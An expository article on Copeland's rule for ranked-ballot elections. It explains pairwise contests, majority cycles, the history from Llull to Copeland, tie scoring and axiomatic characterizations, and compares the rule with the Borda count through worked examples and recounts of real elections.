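# Copeland's rule: combining rankings by counting pairwise wins and ignoring margins

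## Ranked ballots and pairwise majority contests

Copeland's rule is a method for choosing among three or more candidates when each voter ranks them from best to worst. It works like a round-robin tournament. Each candidate faces every other candidate one-on-one, and the one that more voters rank higher wins that contest. The candidate with the most wins is elected. A win by one vote counts the same as a unanimous win. The rule can also be used to choose among policies, sports teams or a language model's answers to one prompt.

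Copeland's rule belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates, an odd number of voters and a single winner, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and never makes a winner lose by gaining a vote. No method has an equally simple justification when there are three or more candidates. Copeland's rule applies majority rule to each pair of candidates and records only the result of each contest, ignoring the margin by which the winner won.

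### From rankings to contests

A ranking is a list of all the candidates in order of preference, here without ties. It has to be transitive: a voter who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The full collection of rankings that the voters submit is the profile. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1973) built the following one, with nine voters and five candidates, to compare voting rules (his candidates had other letters):

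- 4 voters: A > B > C > D > E
- 3 voters: E > D > A > C > B
- 2 voters: B > C > E > D > A

A pairwise contest compares two candidates by how many voters rank each above the other. Each voter needs to submit only one ranking, because it orders every pair of candidates. The group of four and the group of three rank A above B, and the remaining two voters rank B above A, so A wins 7 to 2. The margin is the winner's votes minus the loser's, here 5. D beats A by a margin of only 1, with five voters ranking D higher and four ranking A higher.

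There are ten contests among five candidates, and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 among *m* candidates. The table shows all ten results. Each entry is the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 2 | 3 | – | 6 | 6 |
| **D** | 5 | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
| **E** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | – |

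A candidate that wins all its pairwise contests is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. A profile can have at most one, since two would each have to beat the other. One argument for electing this candidate is stability. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) explains that if the group picks anyone else, a majority of voters prefer the Condorcet winner and can together overthrow the choice.

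The nine-voter profile has no Condorcet winner. B comes closest, with comfortable wins over C, D and E, but it loses to A by 7 to 2. A also beats C by 7 to 2 but loses to D and E by one vote each.

### How consistent voters produce a cycle

It may seem that somebody ought to come out on top. If each voter's ranking runs cleanly from best to worst, why should the majority's preferences not do so too? Three voters and three candidates are enough to show why not:

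- Voter 1: A > B > C
- Voter 2: B > C > A
- Voter 3: C > A > B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by 2 to 1. The result is a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single voter who ranked A above B and B above C would have to rank A above C.

Each of the three voters has a consistent ranking, but a different pair forms the majority in each contest, so the majority results need not be consistent with one another. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1954 that this should not be surprising, because a society is not an organism and the idea of collective rationality has no meaning for it. That may be right, but a group may still have to choose someone, and whichever candidate these voters pick, two of them would prefer the same other candidate.

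A cycle can also consist entirely of lopsided contests. The same pattern extends to ten candidates and ten voters if each voter's ranking is the previous voter's with the last candidate moved to the top. Each candidate then loses to some other candidate by 9 votes to 1. Whoever wins, nine voters prefer a particular replacement, a different group of nine prefers another candidate to that replacement, and so on around the loop.

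The nine-voter profile also contains cycles. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats D by 6 to 3, and D beats A by 5 to 4. A rule that uses margins can take the different sizes of these wins into account, but one that ignores margins must treat the 5–4 win the same as the 7–2 win.

### How much of the ballots a rule uses

Some voting rules require the complete ballots, others only the table of pairwise vote counts, and a few only the winner of each pairwise contest.

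Reducing ballots to a table of pairwise counts loses information. Suppose two voters submit A > B > C and C > B > A. Every contest is a 1–1 tie, as it would be if they had submitted B > A > C and C > A > B instead. The two tables are identical, but A has a first-place vote only in the first case. The table therefore isn't enough to determine the plurality winner, the candidate with the most first-place votes. Reducing the table to a list of who won each contest also loses the margins, so a 7–2 win and a 5–4 win are recorded the same way.

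Fishburn had already drawn part of this distinction in 1973, when he separated rules that depend only on the majority's preference in each pair from rules that depend on more. That discussion covered only rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In 1977 he gave the classes the names still used in the field. A rule is in class C1 if it needs only the list of who beat whom, including any ties. It is in C2 if it needs the pairwise vote counts but nothing more. All other rules are in C3.

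Copeland's rule is in C1, and the Borda count, its oldest rival, is in C2. People usually describe the Borda count as a points system, with more points for a higher place on each ballot. A candidate's points equal its total votes across all its pairwise contests, so the Borda count can be computed from the table without the ballots.

The classes show which changes in the votes can affect a rule's outcome. If A's 7–2 win over B shrank to 5–4 with every other result unchanged, a C2 rule could give a different answer, but no C1 rule could. The numbering does not rank rules by how much data they use. Plurality is in C3 although it uses only first choices, while the Borda count, which is affected by every position on every ballot, is in C2.

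In Fishburn's profile that difference decides the election. B wins three contests, A, C and E win two each, and D wins one, so Copeland's rule elects B. The Borda count elects A, which gets 22 votes across its four contests to B's 20. Seven of the nine voters prefer A to B, but five prefer D to A and five prefer E to A, so each rule's winner loses at least one majority contest. Copeland's rule treats each of A's narrow defeats the same as B's large one, while the Borda count gives the large defeat more weight.

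Fishburn admitted that he had designed his examples to "bring out the worst" in the methods, and he ran a computer comparison to see how often the two rules disagree. For each combination of 3 to 21 voters (odd numbers only) and 3 to 9 candidates, the program drew 1,000 profiles of random rankings. With three voters and three candidates, the rules had a winner in common all 1,000 times. The lowest figure was 838, for 17 voters and nine candidates. These counts slightly overstate agreement because they include cases where one rule produced a tie and the other picked only one of the tied candidates. The two rules gave exactly the same set of winners in about 85 percent of the agreeing cases with three candidates and about 70 percent with nine. Real electorates do not rank at random, so these results don't give a rate for actual elections, but they do show that the rules can disagree without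 a contrived profile.

### From Llull to Copeland

The rule is named after Arthur Copeland, but Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Catalan mystic and poet, described a version of it nearly seven centuries earlier. In *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) edited and translated his three texts on elections.

The clearest is the *Artifitium electionis personarum* ("a system for the election of persons"), which Llull wrote before 1283. Sixteen members of a church chapter are to elect a prelate from among themselves. Each gets a letter, and a triangular chart has one cell for each of the 120 pairs of letters. The two people in the first cell leave the hall. The other fourteen say under oath which of the two is worthier, and the one with more votes gets a dot by their letter. Nobody writes down the vote totals. The pair come back in and the next pair is called. After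 120 rounds, the person with the most dots is elected. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate this would have taken between 10 and 20 hours. They say nobody knows whether any community ever tried it.

Llull returned to the idea in about 1283, in his novel *Blaquerna*. In it, a convent of twenty nuns chooses seven electors, who compare nine candidates for abbess in 36 pairs. The winner is the one with "the most votes in the most cells", which could mean either adding up votes or counting wins, and the Catalan original uses one word, *veus*, for both. In the 1930s the scholar Martin Honecker treated the two readings as the same. Hägele and Pukelsheim favor counting wins because, they argue, the nuns record only who won each comparison and so have no vote totals to add up. That seems right, though it rests on their reading of a short phrase about what the nuns write down.

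Histories of voting often date Copeland's rule to 1299, the year of Llull's third text, *De arte eleccionis*, but that text describes a different procedure. Two candidates stand up, the loser sits down, the winner faces the next candidate, and whoever wins the last round is elected. Nine candidates then need only 8 contests instead of 36, but when there is a cycle, the winner can depend on the order of the contests. In the three-voter example above, the candidate who enters last always wins. According to *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* (Drton, Hägele and colleagues, 2001), only the procedures in Llull's two earlier texts elect the candidate with the most victories.

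Llull ignored margins for a religious reason. He thought that one candidate was the worthiest in the sight of God and that the procedure would find that person, so he was not trying to balance people's preferences. Hägele and Pukelsheim compare each contest to a trial by combat, where the truth is on the victor's side no matter how hard the fight was.

Llull's work was then largely forgotten. Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century German churchman, copied out the 1299 text, probably in Paris in 1428, and later proposed a points system equivalent to the Borda count. The *Artifitium* came to scholars' attention only in 1959. By then the subject had started again without it in France, where Jean-Charles de Borda published his points system in 1781 and Condorcet published his study of majority voting in 1785. Condorcet saw that majorities can cycle and proposed a way of choosing when they do.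 According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice*, theorists have since catalogued dozens of rules, including Copeland's, that elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and do something else if there isn't. Drton and colleagues complain that before 1990, writers on elections ignored Llull entirely and credited his system to Condorcet.

Copeland's contribution was a mimeographed paper for a University of Michigan seminar on applications of mathematics to the social sciences, which he never published. Bibliographies list it as Copeland (1951), *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function*, although Fishburn dates it to 1950 and also refers readers to a 1954 article by Goodman. A "social welfare function" is a rule that ranks all the candidates rather than just picking a winner, so the title suggests that Copeland wanted a full ranking. The version that Fishburn calls "Copeland's function" scores each candidate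 by its wins minus its losses.

When no contest is tied, wins minus losses puts the candidates in the same order as Llull's dots. Copeland's score gives nothing to either side of a tied contest, which has the same effect on the final order as giving each side half a win. Llull gave each side a full dot, the same as for a win. A candidate who ties all four of its contests would get 4 dots from him, ahead of a candidate with two wins, a tie and a loss, who gets 3. Under Copeland's scoring, the first candidate has 0 and the second has 1, so their order is reversed. Ties were possible in Llull's chapter because sending two of the sixteen out of the hall left an even number to vote.

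## Computing Copeland scores

Copeland's rule takes nothing more than counting and sorting:

1. Collect a ranking of the candidates from every voter.
2. For each pair of candidates, count how many voters rank each one above the other, and enter both counts in a table.
3. Compare the two counts. The candidate with the higher count wins that contest, and equal counts make a tie.
4. Give each candidate 1 point for every win and half a point for every tie. The total is its Copeland score.
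5. Sort the candidates by score. The one at the top wins the election.

Each contest is worth one point in total, so the scores of *m* candidates must add up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2. This is a quick way to check a hand count. The scores in Fishburn's nine-voter example were 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5 × 4/2 = 10.

The second step takes nearly all the computation. With *n* voters it requires *n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45,000 for a thousand voters and ten candidates, which a computer can do easily. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of voters and roughly with the square of the number of candidates. This growth is polynomial, and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes that the same is true of the Borda count. Under some other voting rules, finding the winner is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is sure to stay fast as elections get bigger.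 Polling stations can count separately and add their tables together, but they have to send in the vote counts, because a list of who won each contest locally isn't enough to work out who won overall.

Voters don't need consistent rankings, since the later steps use only the table and each pairwise preference can be entered there directly. Llull let electors judge each pair separately, so one person could prefer C to D, D to E and E to C. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, give the example of Bob, who is often in a hurry. He prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because better food is worth a slightly longer wait. But he prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant, because that wait is too long.

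### How much a tie is worth

Suppose a candidate wins *w* contests, ties *t* and loses *l*. Faliszewski and colleagues cover the different ways of scoring ties with one formula, in which α can be any fraction from 0 to 1:

score = *w* + α*t*

The usual Copeland score gives α = ½ point for a tie. Llull's gives α = 1, and some writers use α = 0. Copeland's own version, wins minus losses, ranks candidates in the same order as α = ½ because every candidate has *m* − 1 contests, so *w* − *l* equals 2(*w* + ½*t*) − (*m* − 1). *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) uses Copeland's version.

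Other values of α can change the order. A candidate with two wins and two losses scores 2 whatever α is, while one with a win and three ties scores 1 + 3α. The second candidate is ahead if α is more than ⅓, as it is under the usual scoring, but behind if ties earn nothing. The choice of α makes no difference without ties, which can't occur when an odd number of voters give complete rankings. In a small committee with an even number of members, it's worth settling α before the vote.

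Papers use the name "Copeland" for different values of α, the number of points each candidate gets for a pairwise tie. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) uses "Copeland" for α = 0 and "Llull" for α = 1, with a footnote warning that other papers use "Copeland" for α = ½.

### Ballots that leave candidates out

Many voters rank only the candidates they like or know. Suppose 100 people vote as follows:

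- 31 voters: A > E > C > D > B
- 30 voters: B > A > E
- 29 voters: C > D > B
- 10 voters: D > A > E

Only the first group ranked everyone. The usual approach, which Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, also follows, is to treat all the unranked candidates as tied at the bottom of the ballot. The 29 voters who wrote C > D > B then count as preferring B to A and B to E, but they add nothing to either side of the contest between A and E. The full counts, laid out like the earlier table, are:

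| | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 41 | 71 | 61 | 71 | 3 |
| **B** | 59 | – | 30 | 30 | 59 | 2 |
| **C** | 29 | 60 | – | 60 | 29 | 2 |
| **D** | 39 | 70 | 10 | – | 39 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 41 | 71 | 61 | – | 2 |

A beats C, D and E but loses to B by 59 to 41. Every other candidate loses at least two contests, so there is no Condorcet winner, and A wins with a Copeland score of 3.

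B's win over A depends on how blanks are counted. Of B's 59 votes, 29 came from people who didn't rank A, and 10 of A's 41 came from people who didn't rank B. If a blank might mean "I don't know this candidate" rather than "I like this candidate least", it would make more sense to count only the voters who ranked both candidates in a pair. A and E would then each beat B by 31 to 30, and the other eight contests would keep the same winners. That would make A the Condorcet winner, and the full order would be A, E, C, D, B.

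That order is the same as the ballot of the 31 voters who ranked everyone, and throwing out the incomplete ballots would give the same result. Both approaches give a lot of power to voters who rank everyone. That seems hard to defend when the other voters left candidates out because they disliked them, but easier when there are dozens of candidates and nobody could be expected to know them all.

Some other approaches give the same results in this example. Giving each side half a vote when a voter ranked neither candidate adds the same amount to both counts, so it never changes who wins a contest. *Drawing a Map of Elections* defines a win as being preferred by more than half of all voters. Every winner in the table has at least 59 votes out of 100, so each also wins under this definition. But a candidate who led by 45 to 10, with the other 45 voters ranking neither, would win under the usual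 definition and only tie under the stricter one. The two definitions always agree when everyone ranks every candidate.

### What a top score guarantees

A Condorcet winner always comes first. It wins all *m* − 1 of its contests, while every other candidate has lost to it and can score at most *m* − 2, even if a tie earns a full point. The result therefore holds for every α, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) also notes.

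The Copeland winner is always in the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of candidates whose members all beat every candidate outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the only member. Suppose the set has *k* members. Each beats all *m* − *k* outsiders, so it scores at least *m* − *k*. An outsider loses to all *k* members and has only *m* − *k* − 1 other contests, so it can't score more than that. Every member therefore finishes above every outsider. The Smith set doesn't always rule anyone out, and in both the nine-voter and the 100-voter examples it contains all five candidates.

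When there are no ties, a Copeland winner may lose to another candidate, but it then beats someone who beats that candidate. In the 100-voter example, A loses to B, but A beats C and C beats B. To see why this always happens, suppose a Copeland winner X loses to Y. If nobody X beats could beat Y, then Y would beat all of them as well as X. Y would have at least one more win than X, so X couldn't have the top score.

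Ties weaken this only slightly. If X loses to Y, there is still a third candidate Z such that X beats or ties Z, Z beats or ties Y, and at most one of these two results is a tie. Otherwise Y would do at least as well as X against every third candidate and, having also beaten X, would have a higher score.

Sanver and Selçuk (2010), in *A characterization of the Copeland solution*, used this property to describe the rule in terms of steps. They added up the steps a candidate X needs to reach every other candidate: one for each candidate X beats directly, two for each one it can reach only through an intermediary, and so on. A Copeland winner with *w* wins needs one step for each win and two for each loss, for a total of 2(*m* − 1) − *w*. Sanver and Selçuk proved that, when there are no ties, the Copeland winners are exactly the candidates with the smallest total. In the 100-voter example, A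 needs 5 steps, B and C need 6, E needs 7 and D needs 8. E has as many wins as B and C but needs three steps to reach A, through C (or D) and then B.

The candidates who can reach everyone in at most two steps form the uncovered set, which is A, B and C in this example. Copeland winners always belong to it, a result Sanver and Selçuk credit to Nicholas Miller in 1980. Moulin showed in *Choosing from a tournament* (1986) that the winners can be a dominated part of the set. Here the winner, A, loses to B, which is also in the set. Proofs about how much welfare voters can lose under Copeland's rule also use the two-step property.

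When there is no Condorcet winner, it seems natural to elect the candidate who comes closest to being one. Holliday explains that who comes closest depends on how one measures closeness. Copeland's rule picks the candidate who needs the fewest contest results reversed. Another measure is the number of new voters a candidate would need to win every contest. In Fishburn's nine-voter example, Copeland's winner is B, which lost only one contest but lost it by 7 to 2, so it would need six new supporters to win it. A is closer by the second measure because it lost two contests, both by 5 to 4, and two new supporters would be enough to win both.

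### Changing the ballots or the candidates

If a voter moves X up a ballot and leaves the other candidates in the same order, X can't fall in the Copeland ranking. X gains a vote against each candidate it passes, so its result in each of those contests stays the same or improves. No other contest changes, so X's score can't fall and no other candidate's score can rise. In instant-runoff voting, however, moving up can make a candidate lose by changing the order in which others drop out.

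This guarantee covers changes to an existing ballot but not the addition of a new one. A new ballot with X first and Y second gives Y a vote against every candidate except X. If X's results stay the same and three of Y's ties become wins, Y gains a point and a half and may pass X. A voter can therefore make their favorite lose by voting. Merlin and Saari (1997), in *Copeland method .2. Manipulation, monotonicity, and paradoxes*, worked out which profiles allow such problems.

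The Copeland winner can also depend on which losing candidates are running. In Fishburn's example, B wins with three victories, over C, D and E. If D and E withdraw, B has only one victory left, while A beats both B and C and becomes the Condorcet winner, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. In the 100-voter example, A would lose to B if C and D withdrew.

Saari and Merlin (1996), in *The Copeland method*, used geometry to characterize all the ways a Copeland ranking can change as candidates enter or leave. They also characterized how Copeland rankings relate to those from positional methods, which give points for each place on a ballot. They report that this analysis revealed new strengths and flaws in the rule.

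### Rubinstein's axioms

Copeland proposed the rule without showing that any set of principles leads to it and no other. According to Sanver and Selçuk, Ariel Rubinstein was the first to do that with axioms, in 1980. Rubinstein's setting was a round-robin tournament in which each pair of players meets once and someone always wins. A ranking method takes the list of results and puts the players in order, possibly with some of them level. Rubinstein proved that ranking by number of wins is the only method that satisfies three axioms:

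- **Anonymity.** Names don't matter. If two players swap all their results, they also swap places in the ranking.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If player I ranks at least as high as player J, and one of I's losses becomes a win, then I ranks strictly above J.
- **Independence.** The order of I and J depends only on matches that involve at least one of them.

Three players in a cycle show how the axioms work. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same list of results, so anonymity requires all three to rank equally. If A's loss to C becomes a win, positive responsiveness puts A above both others. Independence allows this kind of reasoning to extend to more players, because matches between other players can't affect the order of the two being compared.

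Rubinstein's independence axiom is weaker than Kenneth Arrow's better-known independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition makes the order of A and B depend only on how voters rank those two. Rubinstein's also lets A's result against C count, and excludes only results that involve neither A nor B, such as C's against D. Holliday calls it "Independence of Irrelevant Defeats" and finds it quite intuitive.

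Independence is less convincing when players haven't all met. Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, gives the example of Swiss-system tournaments, in which some players have an easier schedule than others. Judging the strength of a player's opponents requires looking at their other matches, which independence doesn't allow. Csató proved that no method for ranking from incomplete comparisons can satisfy both independence and self-consistency, which requires, among other things, that a player rank above another who got the same results against weaker opponents. The conflict disappears in round-robins. Ranked ballots normally give a result for every pair, but the conflict can arise in data where some pairs were never compared.

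Rubinstein's setting, rather than any of his three axioms, excludes margins, because its only input is a list of who beat whom. In *The Outflow Ranking Method for Weighted Directed Graphs*, van den Brink and Gilles (2006) found that when results can have different sizes, versions of the same three axioms no longer pick out a single method. One method that satisfies all three multiplies the number of opponents a player beats by the total size of the player's results. They needed a fourth axiom, about combining two sets of results, to leave only the method that adds up the sizes.

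Rubinstein had already reached a similar conclusion with Shmuel Nitzan in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981). They treated each voter as one round of a tournament, so the input now included how many voters preferred each candidate in a pair. They kept anonymity, which they called neutrality, and a form of positive responsiveness, and added two axioms. Cancellation requires all the candidates to be level if every pairwise contest is a tie. Consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters each rank A at least as high as B, the combined group does too. Only the Borda count satisfies all four. They also tested a method that ranks candidates by majority wins, with ties counting as wins, and uses total votes only to separate candidates who are level. It satisfies the other three axioms but not consistency.

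Consistency is therefore the axiom that rules out counting wins in their setting, and a small example shows how Copeland's rule violates it. Suppose seven voters in one town submit these ballots:

- 3 voters: A > B > C
- 3 voters: B > C > A
- 1 voter: C > A > B

A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 6 to 1, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Five voters in another town submit these:

- 2 voters: B > A > C
- 2 voters: C > B > A
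- 1 voter: A > C > B

There, B beats A by 4 to 1, A beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats B by 3 to 2. Each town has a cycle, so Copeland's rule ties the three candidates in both. When the towns pool their ballots, B beats A by 7 to 5 and C by 8 to 4, so B wins outright. B has one large win and one narrow loss in each town, but the Copeland scores for the separate towns don't reflect those margins.

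## Adding up votes instead of wins with the Borda count

The Borda count would have elected B in both of those towns and in the pooled vote, because it takes account of the size of every win and loss. It is usually defined by points rather than contests. With *m* candidates, each voter gives *m* − 1 points to their top candidate, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. Some versions run from *m* down to 1, which gives every candidate one extra point per voter and leaves the order unchanged.

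### Points and pairwise votes are the same thing

On the ballot A > B > C > D, A gets 3 points and has three candidates below it, B gets 2 and has two below it, and so on. A candidate's points from a ballot always equal the number of candidates it beats there, and each of those is one vote in a pairwise contest. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* writes the total in both ways:

Borda score of X = sum over voters of (candidates the voter ranks below X) = sum over opponents Y of (voters who rank X above Y)

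The first sum adds X's points ballot by ballot, and the second adds the entries in X's row of the table of pairwise counts. In Fishburn's nine-voter example, A is first on four ballots, third on three and last on two, which gives 4 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 22 points. A's row in the table gives the same total, 7 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 22.

Borda knew this and set out both ways of counting in *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*, which de Grazia translated in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953). He preferred the points because a long list of candidates would need too many separate contests.

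Copeland's rule and the Borda count therefore start from the same row of numbers. The Borda count adds them as they are, while Copeland's rule first rounds each one to 1, ½ or 0 and then adds them.

The Borda count also gives the same order as adding up margins, with each loss counted as a negative margin. If X gets *v* of the *n* votes in a contest, its margin there is 2*v* − *n*, so over all *m* − 1 contests:

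sum of X's margins = 2 × (Borda score of X) − *n*(*m* − 1)

Goto and Nakada (2026) use this version in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* because all the candidates' scores then add up to zero. A positive score means that a candidate's Borda score is above the average, which is *n*(*m* − 1)/2.

*Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007) explains that the Borda count and its rescaled versions are the only ways of giving points for ballot positions that can be worked out from the pairwise table. The earlier example of two pairs of ballots with identical tables shows why. A is first and last in one pair and second twice in the other. If A's score depends only on the table, it must be the same for both pairs, so the points for first and last place must add up to twice the points for second. The gaps between places are therefore equal, as in the Borda count.

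Some papers attach Copeland's name to the Borda count. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses "Copeland" for a method that counts every individual comparison an item wins, which is the Borda count when each pair gets the same number of comparisons. *Aggregation* calls the Borda score a "soft Copeland score". This usage has some historical basis. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* credits Copeland with the idea of summing pairwise differences, but notes that his name normally goes only with scores taken from a single relation such as majority preference.

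### Fifty-one voters against forty-nine

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows:

- 51 voters: A > B > C
- 49 voters: B > C > A

A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 100 to 0.

| | A | B | C | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 51 | 51 | 2 | 102 |
| **B** | 49 | – | 100 | 1 | 149 |
| **C** | 49 | 0 | – | 0 | 49 |

The ballots give the same Borda scores. A gets 2 points from each of the 51 voters and none from the rest, for a total of 102. B gets 1 point from each of the 51 and 2 from each of the other 49, for a total of 149. C gets 1 point from each of the 49, for a total of 49.

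A is the Condorcet winner, so Copeland's rule elects A. The Borda count elects B by 47 points, because B gets two votes fewer than A in the contest between them but 49 more than A against C. The contests against C decide the Borda result, whether or not they show anything about how strongly the voters feel.

### Changing a few ballots

If one of the 51 voters swaps A and B, the contest between them becomes a 50–50 tie and their Copeland scores become equal. If a second voter does the same, B beats A by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner. These two changes reverse the Copeland result but move A's and B's Borda scores by only two points each.

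A different change has the opposite effect. Suppose all 49 voters in the second group move A above C, so their ballots become B > A > C. A now beats C by 100 to 0 instead of 51 to 49. No Copeland score changes, but A's Borda score rises by 49 and A overtakes B.

| Ballots | Copeland scores (A, B, C) | Borda scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 102, 149, 49 |
| One of the 51 swaps A and B | 1½, 1½, 0 | 101, 150, 49 |
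| Two of the 51 swap A and B | 1, 2, 0 | 100, 151, 49 |
| All 49 move A above C | 2, 1, 0 | 151, 149, 0 |

Swapping two adjacent candidates on a ballot always moves one Borda point from one to the other. Under Copeland's rule, the same swap has no effect unless the pairwise contest between them is within two votes of a tie, and then it can change the winner. This is a concern if the 100 voters are a sample of a larger group, since a 51–49 result could easily be due to chance in who was asked.

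The last row shows that the Borda count has a weakness too. Its winner changes from B to A, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. The winner would still have changed if only 48 of the 49 voters had moved C to the bottom.

### A majority's first choice can lose

The most common complaint about the Borda count is that it can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first, as it rejects A in the original example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) discusses the rule because a standard way of training language models imitates it, and gives an example with five voters choosing a color. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6, but without green, blue would win by 3 to 2.

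The majority can be much bigger than that. Suppose a share *p* of the voters put A first and B second, and everyone else puts B first and A last. With *m* candidates, A averages (*m* − 1)*p* points per voter, and B averages (*m* − 2)*p* + (*m* − 1)(1 − *p*). B is ahead whenever *p* is less than (*m* − 1)/*m*. This threshold is two-thirds with three candidates and nine-tenths with ten, so A could be the first choice of 89 percent of voters in a ten-candidate election and still lose. These ballots are the worst case for A, so A is sure to win if its share of first choices is above the threshold.

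Only an unusual set of ballots comes anywhere near that limit, but smaller majorities can lose in real elections. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted 421 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates. One was the 2022 race for Alaska's House District 6, between the Republican Sarah Vance and two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. Vance was the first choice on 4,960 of 9,519 ballots, or 52 percent, and won.

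Many of those voters listed only one name, so anyone recounting the ballots with Borda has to choose how to score the unranked candidates. Fox and Bruyns favor sharing the unassigned points equally among them. In the pairwise table, this gives each of two candidates half a vote when a ballot ranks neither, which can change a Borda ranking but not a Copeland score. In the earlier 100-voter example with incomplete ballots, sharing the points moves B from a tie for second place to fourth.

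Under this averaged count, Flora beats Vance by 92.5 points. The pairwise margins show how:

- Vance beats Flora by 608 votes.
- Vance beats Bryant by 2,873 votes.
- Flora beats Bryant by 4,274 votes.

Most of Vance's supporters ranked nobody else and so did nothing to help Bryant against Flora, while 2,118 of Flora's supporters ranked Bryant above Vance. Flora's margin over Bryant was 1,401 votes larger than Vance's. With three candidates, the loser of a head-to-head contest finishes ahead of the winner in the Borda count if the loser's margin over the third candidate exceeds the winner's by more than twice the head-to-head margin. Flora lost to Vance by 608 votes, and 1,401 is more than twice that, so Flora finishes ahead of Vance in the Borda count.

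Vance still wins under another version, in which unranked candidates get no points but the first choice gets full points. I don't think that version is better in general, since it rewards voters for listing only one name.

The 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president was much closer. Donovan Richards beat Elizabeth Crowley by 92,222 to 91,153 among voters who ranked at least one of them, and he beat the third candidate, Jimmy Van Bramer, so Copeland's rule would elect him. All five versions of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tried elect Crowley, who had the larger win over Van Bramer. Overruling a majority won by 1,069 votes in an electorate of 195,096 seems a less serious fault than overruling most voters' first choice.

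### A winner can have only narrow wins

Copeland's rule has the opposite fault. In the 51–49 example it elects A, whom 49 of the 100 voters rank last, over B, whom everyone ranks first or second. A wins both pairwise contests by only two votes. A is still a Condorcet winner, so a majority prefers A to each rival.

The result is harder to defend when there is no Condorcet winner. Take Fishburn's nine-voter example, where Copeland's rule elects B despite its large loss to A, and add twelve voters:

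- 6 voters: A > B > C > D > E
- 6 voters: E > D > C > A > B

The two new groups cancel out in every contest except the one between A and B, where all twelve voters prefer A. B now loses to A by 19 to 2 and beats each of the others by 12 to 9. Its Copeland score is still 3, the highest. The Borda scores are 52 for A, 41 for C, 40 for E, 39 for D and 38 for B, so Copeland's rule elects the candidate that comes last in the Borda count.

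### When the rules have to agree

With two candidates, both rules are the same as majority rule. They also produce the same ranking if every contest has the same margin, because a candidate's total margin is then its wins minus its losses, multiplied by that margin.

Even when margins differ, a Condorcet winner is certain to win the Borda count if its own margins are large enough. Let *s* be its smallest margin, and let *M* be the largest margin in any contest between two other candidates. The Condorcet winner's margins add up to at least (*m* − 1)*s*. A rival loses to it by at least *s* and gains at most *M* from each of its other *m* − 2 contests, so the rival's total is at most (*m* − 2)*M* − *s*. The Condorcet winner must therefore come first if *s* is more than (*m* − 2)/*m* of *M*, which is a third with three candidates and 80 percent with ten. The 51–49 example fails this condition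 because *s* is 2 and *M* is 100. Many Condorcet winners that fail it still win the Borda count.

A Condorcet winner still can't come last under the Borda count, because its margins are all positive and its score is therefore above average. Similarly, a candidate that loses every contest has a below-average score and can't win.

Goto and Nakada study rules that use this fact to combine the two approaches. One of them, the Nanson rule, removes every candidate whose Borda score is average or below, recounts the ballots without them, and repeats. A Condorcet winner survives every round. In the 51–49 example the average is 100, so the rule removes C, which has 49 points, and A then beats B by 51 to 49.

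### How often they agree in practice

Copeland's rule always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so part of the answer depends on how often one exists. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only 74 percent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had one.

The Borda count usually elects the same candidate as Copeland's rule. Of Fox and Bruyns's 421 elections, 419 had a Condorcet winner, whom Copeland's rule always elects. The averaged Borda count elected someone else in 13 of those 419, or 3.1 percent. In the 228 elections where a majority shared a first choice, it rejected that candidate only once, in the Alaska race. These results probably overstate the rules' agreement a little, because the data include some two-candidate races, where the rules can't differ. The voters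 were also filling in ballots for instant-runoff counts and might have ranked the candidates differently under Borda.

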